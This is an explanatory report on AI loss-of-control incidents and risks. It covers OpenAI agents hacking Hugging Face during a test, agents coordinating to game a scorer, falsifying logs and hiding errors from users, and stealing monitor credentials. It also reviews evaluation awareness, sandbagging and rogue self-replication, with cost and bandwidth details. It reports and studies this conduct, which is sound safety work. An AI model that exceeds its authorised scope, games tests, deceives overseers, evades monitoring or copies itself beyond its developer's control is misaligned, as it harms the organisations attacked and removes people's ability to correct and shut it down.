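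Others, including the computer scientist Cal Newport and the website Techdirt, object to the word "rogue". Willison files the episode under "accidental cyberattacks". A July article in Fortune (2026) argued that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

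OpenAI gave the agents their goal, which was to pass a test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold.

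Training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that agents probed forbidden systems more often as training went on.

METR read the agents' reasoning and found that many of them recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, contrary to the claim that they did not know what they were doing. They joined because they thought it would help the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% quickly took part.

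METR's findings also complicate Russell's account of the agents' motive. He said that they went to steal information to do well in the exam, and Hugging Face's investigators likewise believed that they were after reference solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the correct answer to every task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without targeting Hugging Face.

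OpenAI attributes the episode to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That explains July well, but agents also misbehaved when they were not taking a cybersecurity test. They bypassed protections on US government websites while looking for public information, as Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reported, and in at least 53 cases they sent an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an outside site for no good reason.

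Russell is right that people lost control as the UN panel defines it, because they could not reliably constrain the agents. The critics are also right that nobody has shown the agents rebelled. Even METR's term "rogue deployment" doesn't quite fit, because OpenAI started these agents itself and then lost track of what they were doing.

An agent's motive matters less to whether a loss of control becomes permanent than the debate over motive might suggest. Motive affects whether an agent will resist a shutdown, and the evidence on that is mildly reassuring so far. It does not affect whether people can find the machines the agent runs on and turn them off. An agent that disables an alarm because it misread an instruction leaves the same gap in monitoring as one that does so to hide.

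### What detected cases cannot show

People regained control in every case described here whose outcome is public. This is partly because these are all cases that someone discovered. If agents were still running somewhere without anyone's knowledge, they would not be on any list.

Suppose a company listed 80 incidents and had recovered from all of them. If the 80 were a random sample of all incidents, the true rate of failed recovery would probably be below about 4%. But they are not a random sample, because incidents that nobody can find are the hardest to recover from and the least likely to be counted. More successful recoveries cannot correct this bias without separate evidence about how many incidents go unnoticed.

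Some evidence shows that OpenAI's monitoring missed a lot. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion 54 days after it happened, during a review of past activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. When it investigated the September training run, it found other agents that had reached the outside world by the same route, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of those cases. Reviewers had also misread some alerts. If an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, they could take this as a sign that it had never got out.

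OpenAI is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. The review will take months. Until it ends, recent cases will make detection look faster than it is, because those that take longest to detect will still be missing. An intrusion on 1 November that took as long to surface as the Medicare one would not appear until 25 December.

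Outsiders know less about these incidents than the companies do. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI said that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for such reports (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

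California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges a much larger gap. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claim, and the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. If the figure is right, the public list of cases is incomplete. But the figure includes only cases OpenAI knew about, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

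The records are also in doubt. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. These were small-scale trials, but METR could not rule out subtler falsification, and its automated search had missed at least one known case. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs. Agents may also deceive people. OpenAI separately disclosed that several instances of a model in training had written instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

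Two facts support a less pessimistic reading of these incidents. Agents usually stop running when the task ends or the budget runs out, so an unnoticed incident may already have ended. Nothing suggests that the Medicare agent was still running when OpenAI discovered what it had done. Detection has also become much faster, at least in the best case. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September agent about 15 minutes after it reached the outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

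The September run continued for about two and a half hours, even though OpenAI had said in August that responders should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI revised its procedures again and, within days, paused work on its most advanced models.

Gaps in detection can also lead people to suspect escaped AI when there is none. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. The causes turned out to be mundane, including a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

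A better estimate of what goes unnoticed would have to come from people who search the records without relying on a company's own alarms. OpenAI has begun a pilot that gives four outside organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are hiding unwanted behaviour or getting round safeguards. Inc. Russia reported that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

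## Why might safeguards that hold today stop holding?

Better searches of companies' records would reveal more about past incidents but little about future models. Containing those models depends on four things staying true: agents fail at long covert plans, overseers can read agents' reasoning, tests show how agents will behave in use, and people can keep up with what agents do. Any of these could change even if companies keep all their safeguards in place.

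### Agents fail at long covert plans

METR judged that the AI agents of early 2026 could start a rogue deployment but not defend it, largely because they planned badly. Its best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR tests the model on a large set of software tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it.

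The length of the tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, is growing fast. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast a likely slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown yet. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

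Measurements of time horizons become less reliable as the horizons lengthen, as Kinniment and colleagues noted in their November update. For the longest tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need. Cheating also complicates the measurements. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Excluding such runs makes sense for judging how well a model programs, but less sense for judging whether it could escape, because an escaping agent would exploit any bug it found.

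A 50% success rate is also much too low for an agent that has to stay hidden. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same risk of failing in every hour. It would have a 90% chance of completing a task of about six hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 35 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the model's successors would reach 99% on 40-hour tasks in just under two years. The real risk of failing varies from hour to hour, so that estimate is unreliable, but the example shows how agents can be very bad at staying hidden now and still be improving quickly.

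It is less clear whether models are improving at the right kind of task. METR's update included work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long, realistic jobs in 11 fields. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis noted that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra.

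In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons, meaning the length of tasks AI can complete, than benchmarks do. At an 80% success rate, he writes, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Deceiving an investigator for weeks is more like messy office work than a programming test, so Naam's data are probably the better guide to how well agents could do it. METR has measured rapid growth on checkable tasks, and the claim that agents are improving at long covert plans at a similar rate is an inference from that growth.

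Hacking is closer to the checkable kind of task, because an attacker can usually tell whether each step has worked. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

In September the institute reported on simulated tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install), although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These rates reflect both willingness and skill, because failed attacks weren't counted. The results still show that an agent with a task to finish may become more dangerous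 simply by becoming more competent.

### Overseers can read their reasoning

METR's main reassurance in May was that no leading model could reason at length without writing its reasoning down. That reassurance has since weakened, because OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers tested what the model could solve without a chain of thought. They estimated that it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based on mathematics alone,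 was 30 minutes.

The estimate is rough because the tests are almost too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, according to the original posting, and a benchmark that a model almost always passes cannot measure the limit of its abilities.

Even if an agent can do half an hour of a person's work without revealing its reasoning, that is not enough to plan how to survive an investigation. An agent that pursues a plan for weeks has to keep a record of it somewhere, and overseers can read that record if they know where to look. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a package store, yet the company took about two months to get a full picture of what they were doing. Monitoring may therefore survive in a weaker form, with monitors reading agents' notes and actions when their reasoning reveals less.

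Researchers have measured roughly how much Astra can do without written reasoning, but these tests do not measure how much misbehaviour monitors miss as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a widespread prediction in the AI safety community that agents will learn to reason covertly and so become harder to align.

### Tests reveal how agents behave in use

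Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, and the developer would release it based on a misleading result.

Huang and colleagues measured a closely related ability, situational awareness, which includes recognising the setting a model is in and whether anyone is monitoring it. Their 13 models averaged 0.71 on this measure, but only 0.18 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and 0.21 for sabotaging the mechanisms meant to control them. Most models could tell they were being watched, but few did much about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness but seldom acted on it, while Gemini 3 Pro acted on it considerably more. Huang and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, may explain such differences.

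These measurements cover one group of models, all older than Astra, so they do not establish a trend. But they do show that models already commonly recognise tests, so the protection comes from their reluctance to exploit them. The change that would matter most is the loss of that reluctance, which depends on training that nobody fully understands.

Two tests of Astra show how hard test results can be to interpret. OpenAI modelled one test on the Hugging Face incident, giving a model a difficult or impossible task that may tempt it to go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. The other test, a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, ranked the two models in the opposite order.

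The tests used different tasks and settings, so both results can be correct. Astra may have learned restraint in situations like the Hugging Face one without learning it more generally. It may also recognise a test that resembles a famous incident. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A score of zero on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave on the next. Tamindir reported that in SemiAnalysis's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

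### People can keep up with what agents do

A person spending a minute on each would need nearly 1,200 hours to read the 70,000 messages and files on the board that OpenAI's agents used over five days in July. Keeping up would have taken about 29 people reading for eight hours a day, and they still would not have seen the commands and reasoning of the tens of thousands of agents taking the test.

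Human approval can fail even with one user and one agent. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes its writer's experience trying out Claude Code, a programming agent that needed his permission for potentially harmful actions. He often didn't understand the actions it proposed or the reasons for them, grew tired of the requests, and began giving it blanket permission for many common commands.

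Investigators and testers are short of time too. *The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly now has five days to test a model before release, down from five weeks, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (The New Indian Express). METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. It used five tasks, focused on whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

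People do not have to read everything, however, if alarms show them where to look. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within an hour they had ended the runs and isolated the machines. One agent had invented identities to win approval for malicious code in a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

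Supervision that relies on alarms fails if the alarms fail. The New Indian Express reported that when agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, they also obtained the credentials for the security tool that was supposed to be monitoring those systems.

The evidence on this condition consists mostly of single episodes. Agents produce more than people can read, but these sources don't track how their output compares over time with the hours people spend reviewing it. The gap between output and review would widen if AI speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was doing so, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

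### Would a warning come in time?

If the four conditions weaken gradually, people might see the danger coming. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven indicators to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation, including coordination between AI systems to get round human control
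- deception of people
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations
- gradual drift away from intended behaviour

They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that might signal loss of control, from an indication, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. By February they had found indications of all seven indicators. Level 0 means normal operation, and five warning levels above it describe how serious the indications are.

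| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
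| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale and few ways to contain it |

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to assign to a level. The agents showed two of the indicators, since they acquired resources without permission and coordinated to get around human control. Deception is a third if tricking an automatic scorer counts. The harm was measurable, as Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express. The case resembles Level 4, but that level refers to widespread incidents in production, and these agents were taking a test. It clearly fell short of Level 5, because OpenAI's corrective measures worked once it used them.

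The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is the one that matters for permanence, and the levels include no estimate of how long it would take. The levels also depend on what people have noticed, so an AI system that concealed itself well would produce fewer indications and a lower warning level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, which would leave more time to respond, although people also get used to gradual change more easily.

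Verma (2026) returned to the problem on 3 December in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. She argues that companies quickly locked systems down after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. This matters because people cannot contain a loss of control they have not detected. The known cases support her only in part. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare intrusion but only minutes to flag the September training run, so detection has improved in at least some circumstances. METR's horizons measure capability, but this evidence includes no comparable series for detection. Her comparison is therefore an informed judgement, and it would be hard to disprove because the cases needed to settle it have not been found.

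Huang and colleagues try to use tests to get a warning before any incident occurs. Their framework covers monitoring evasion, misaligned motive (including self-preservation, power-seeking and favouring AI's interests over people's) and harm-enabling capability (autonomy, hacking and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats). The 13 models they tested were five of Alibaba's Qwen models, five other open-weight models from Chinese companies, and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

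The combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which Huang and colleagues consider below the level that might enable a loss of control. Because the framework multiplies the three factors, that margin could shrink quickly. For example, a model that scored 0.55 on each factor would have a combined score of about 0.17, and raising each factor by a fifth would increase it to about 0.29.

Capability alone did not determine the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulated scenarios than GPT-5.2, which was similarly capable. Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on one factor, misaligned motives, when they reasoned before answering.

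The framework is hard to use as an alarm because nobody knows which score should set it off. Huang and colleagues could check their scores only against simulations, since no real loss of control of the kind they describe has occurred. Some simulations also gave the agent a motive. In one, the agent had instructions to keep a hidden copy of a hacking tool, so a failure there could reflect obedience as easily as any aim of the model's own.

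### Safeguards improve too

The same experiments show that overseers can reduce these failures. Huang and colleagues tried two remedies for one Qwen model, which had failed in 32% of the simulated cases. Further training aimed at its worst motives cut the rate to 25% and barely affected its general abilities. Telling the monitor which forms of evasion to expect helped less, cutting the rate to 30%. With both remedies, the model still got through in 22% of cases.

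Understanding AI argues more broadly for optimism. People have always delegated work to others whose aims might differ from their own, and have developed many ways to supervise them. Most of these methods should carry over to AI agents, and some should work better. Companies can give agents routine tasks and leave the larger decisions to people. The legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire likewise objects to talk of agents "going rogue", because it suggests that the companies could have done little to prevent it. He argues that software without specified limits will try every option, and that computer scientists have known this for decades.

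Both are right that much of the summer's trouble was avoidable, since OpenAI ran the July test without its usual safeguards. Their argument is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on companies accepting slower and more expensive supervision when their competitors may not.

Remedies can also cause new problems. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in November that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) summarises his lectures. OpenAI said that training models to resist prompt injections, which are commands an attacker hides in material an agent reads, might have led the agent to write scripts that secretly copied outgoing email, but the company was not certain, the Hindustan Times reported.

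*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, presents a mathematical model of a race between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. People and cooperative AI produce more cooperative AI and better monitoring, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI, which can evade the monitoring and produce more of its own kind. In the model's central scenario, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and a small disturbance can tip the outcome into a full takeover. EleutherAI acknowledges that this figure depends on the model's assumptions, several of which are very uncertain. The group thinks past AI models could show whether safeguards are winning.

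Its practical proposal depends less on those assumptions. Developers would keep old models, and auditors would test them again whenever better tools became available. Suppose an audit in 2026 finds 40 kinds of misbehaviour in a model, and a better audit in 2027 finds 60 in the same unchanged weights. The first audit missed at least a third of what was there, and audits of the newest models are probably missing a good deal as well. If a third audit in 2028 finds only 62, the auditors may be close to finding everything. (These numbers are invented.)

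This would provide a measure of how detection is changing, which Verma's argument lacks. It would also be hard for a newer model to distort, since the old weights are fixed. But converging results could mean that all the auditors' tools share a blind spot, and outsiders could not do the work unless companies gave them access to the old models. The method is also slow, because each result arrives long after the model it concerns. EleutherAI thinks there is still time because uncooperative models cannot yet keep going without human help. It expects that to change, and thinks the most important thing to understand is how the change would affect the race.

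## What would a model need to keep running outside its developer's control?

To keep going without human help, an AI model would have to run on machines that its developer cannot switch off. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in never ran on such machines. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, stresses in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that somebody could therefore have shut them down if everything else had failed. If a model were running on rented or stolen machines elsewhere, its developer would first have to find the machines and then get their owners to stop it.

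To keep running outside its developer's control, a model would need a copy of its weights, hardware to run them, money, accounts that pass identity checks, and the ability to adapt when people shut a copy down. A person could supply some of these.

### Where the list comes from

In May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described a threat they called self-proliferation, in which an AI system earns money, buys resources, copies and improves itself, and then uses the additional copies to earn more. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan and colleagues trace the idea to that work and regard copying as its core.

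METR set out its own version, the rogue replication threat model, in November 2024. It concerns whether AI systems could acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evade shutdown. METR treats this ability as one of two main precursors of an AI takeover. The other is the ability to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. If models can do neither, METR considers the overall risk of a takeover low, though it says there may be other routes.

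When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it also estimated how far off rogue replication was. The model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR extrapolated aggressively to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even a horizon approaching 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication. A rogue agent would have police and fraud investigators working against it, so it would need to be far more reliable than it is on a benchmark. Agents also do worse in messy settings. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

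That estimate covered six months, which have passed. Leading models can now reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week, about twice the 20 hours METR had in mind. The reassurance of late 2025 therefore no longer applies to the best models. This does not show that they can replicate outside their developers' control, because METR did not name a task length that would be enough.

### A copy of the weights

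No agent is known to have taken a frontier model's weights out of a company. An agent that tried would need access to the files and a way to move them unnoticed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte. If a closed model is of similar size, copying it would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. A company can therefore make copying take much longer by restricting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights.

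Some models have tried to copy themselves in staged tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. The two findings are compatible if models try this only under a particular kind of pressure. Neither is much evidence of whether an attempt would get past a real company's security.

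### Hardware, and getting a copy to run on it

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it once it is trained. A copy could therefore run on a few rented servers, or on other people's servers if the model could break into them.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate skills they would need to keep running outside their developers' control. Its 20 self-replication evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto new machines and keeping access to them. On 11 of these, success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute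 thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing.

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested several of those stages together. They instructed agents to break into a server set up for the test, install a model and the software it needs to act as an agent, and check that it responded. Open-weight models installed copies of themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19%, though it refused in 77 of 124 runs.

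Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These rates again exclude refusals.

The most striking change on this test is in the later stages, where the institute had found models weakest. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, took full control of the target in all 37 of its runs but got the copied model working in only six. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released three months later, got it working in 29 of 36.

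Copies could also make further copies. From a single prompt on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next without human intervention. In repeated laboratory trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% for the second link in the chain and 6% for the third, against different targets. At 6%, a model would succeed about once in every 17 attempts, so it could still spread if it could keep trying and had a large supply of suitable targets.

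The experiment differs most from real conditions in its targets. Each server had one easily exploited weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and it held login details where a real one rarely would. The prompt named the server to attack, and that server had enough chips to run the copy, which few machines on the public internet have. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find such machines, and they think finding them is probably the main obstacle to real-world replication.

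A run also counted as a success once the copy answered, and nobody then tried to remove it. The experiment is strong evidence that current models can install a working copy on a poorly defended machine when told to, but it did not test whether the copy would survive a search.

As scores on such tests rose, two leading developers stopped using autonomous replication to decide when stronger precautions were necessary. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. The company downgraded replication to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that no longer delays a release.

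### Money

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The left side is the agent's expected income over some period. The costs on the right are running the model, using outside tools, renting machines and storage, paying transaction fees, and wasted attempts.

The price of renting chips gives a minimum for these costs. Nvidia's H100 chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a leading open-weight model of about 1,000 gigabytes would fit on 13 of them. That would leave hardly any room for the model's working data, so 16 chips, or two servers of eight, are more realistic. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour.

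| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Income needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 (an older chip) | $1–2 | $24–48 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $120–192 |
| Leading open-weight model, about 1 TB | 16 H100s | $40–64 | $960–1,536 |

One copy of the largest model would have to earn roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day just to rent the chips it runs on. Compressing the weights or finding cheaper chips would lower the bill, but probably not to an amount that agents have been shown to earn. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which an advanced agent succeeded on 2.5% of complete freelance projects. They also cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day, which would cover the smallest model in the table at the lowest rent. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's money-making test.

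The table also suggests a tradeoff for a runaway model, since a version that might earn well is expensive to run and the smaller, cheaper ones are less able to earn. Sharing a model would lower the cost per agent, because one set of chips can serve many agents at once. If 50 agents shared the largest model, each would have to earn about $19 to $31 a day, though serving them all at a useful speed might take more chips.

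Ball calls the cost of computing the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI. This cost does limit the number of copies, because a thousand separate copies of the largest model would need $350 million to $560 million a year and would compete for the same work. Ball expects this competition to push down the price of online odd jobs until the agents earn barely enough to keep running. He thinks many would turn to crime, which sometimes pays better.

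The cost of renting hardware would do little to prevent at least one agent from running outside its developer's control. An agent on stolen hardware pays no rent, though the owner might notice it. A person could also pay the rent, which would be $350,000 to $560,000 a year for one copy of the largest model. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who told him they intend to deliberately release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Rental prices may also keep falling.

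### Accounts that pass identity checks

An agent with money could still have trouble spending it, because banks and some companies that rent out computing power want to know who their customers are, and an agent has no legal identity. Cryptocurrency gets round part of this problem, because whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is practically the same as the ability to acquire resources, since it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. According to Qu and colleagues, some sellers of computing power and AI services already accept cryptocurrency.

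In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, models were relatively good at getting money and computing power. But the evaluations included simplified identity checks for financial services, which are easier to pass than a real bank's checks. An agent might get past a real check by finding a person to pass it on the agent's behalf. Qu and colleagues note that online platforms already let agents hire people.

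This requirement is easier to tighten than most of the others. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and requiring a human to verify some transactions. Ball wants every agent to carry a lasting identifier, linked to the person responsible for it if there is one. He would protect anonymous speech but thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Such a system does not exist, and he doubts the United States could build it. It would also do little to stop agents from stealing computing power or renting it in a country with looser rules.

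### Adapting when a copy is shut down

Qu and colleagues express the condition for persistence as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that a family of copies lasts if new copies start working faster than people remove old ones. In the Palisade experiments, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, a figure the security firm Mandiant published in 2024.

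A model would probably be detected sooner than the ordinary intruders in Mandiant's figure, who do not occupy racks of expensive chips. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect for this reason, although better hardware and algorithms may change that. Stolen computing power is likely to attract attention sooner than rented power, since the owner of a rented machine expects a customer to use it.

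To keep winning the race, the copies would have to change as people learned to recognise them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that natural selection would help, because copies that hid better, earned more or resisted interference would replace the others until the population was adapted to surviving and spreading. Hintze objects that selection needs inherited differences, and a copied file of weights is identical to the original, so a model that spreads by copying its weights replicates without evolving.

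Hintze also tested models that vary from one generation to the next. These tiny language models, with at most about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), wrote out the program and data for training their own offspring. Errors in the text acted as mutations, and the offspring inherited any that did not break the program. Models of this kind could evolve, but Hintze judges that reproducing this way remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model.

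His objection holds for the weights, but a copy might also pass on instructions, notes and tools. These affect an agent's behaviour and could differ between copies that share the same weights. Qu and colleagues describe an agent adapting in this way by proposing a change to its own strategy or code, testing it, and reversing it if results get worse. They acknowledge that agents do this unreliably and can lose abilities they already had. Agents can therefore adapt without their weights evolving, but no experiment described here has shown a population of agents adapting to people who were trying to remove it.

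### Self-sovereign agents

An agent that met all these requirements would be what Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign. They include Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose work Ball draws on. They define such an agent by four properties:

- operational independence: it acts without a person overseeing it in real time
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends what it needs without a fixed human sponsor
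- persistence: it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour and tools as conditions change

They arrange the path to self-sovereignty in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
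| 2. Self-funding | Cover its own costs | The company hosting it shuts it down |
| 3. Replicating | Start new copies faster than people remove them | Conditions change and its methods stop working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods to keep going | No single organisation could |

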